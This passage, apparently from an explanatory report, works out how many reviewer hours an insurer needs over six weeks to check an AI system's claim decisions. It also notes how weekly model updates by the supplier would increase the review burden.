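Over six weeks, the reading takes about 71 hours, including the heavier review at the start. Judging 30 claims a week before seeing the AI's answer adds 24 hours. The total of 95 hours is less than half the 200 needed to read everything, although the insurer also has to test the new version and prepare the practice set. If the supplier changed the model every week, reviewers would have to read about half of each week's output for the opening checks, and the insurer might be better off asking for fewer updates.
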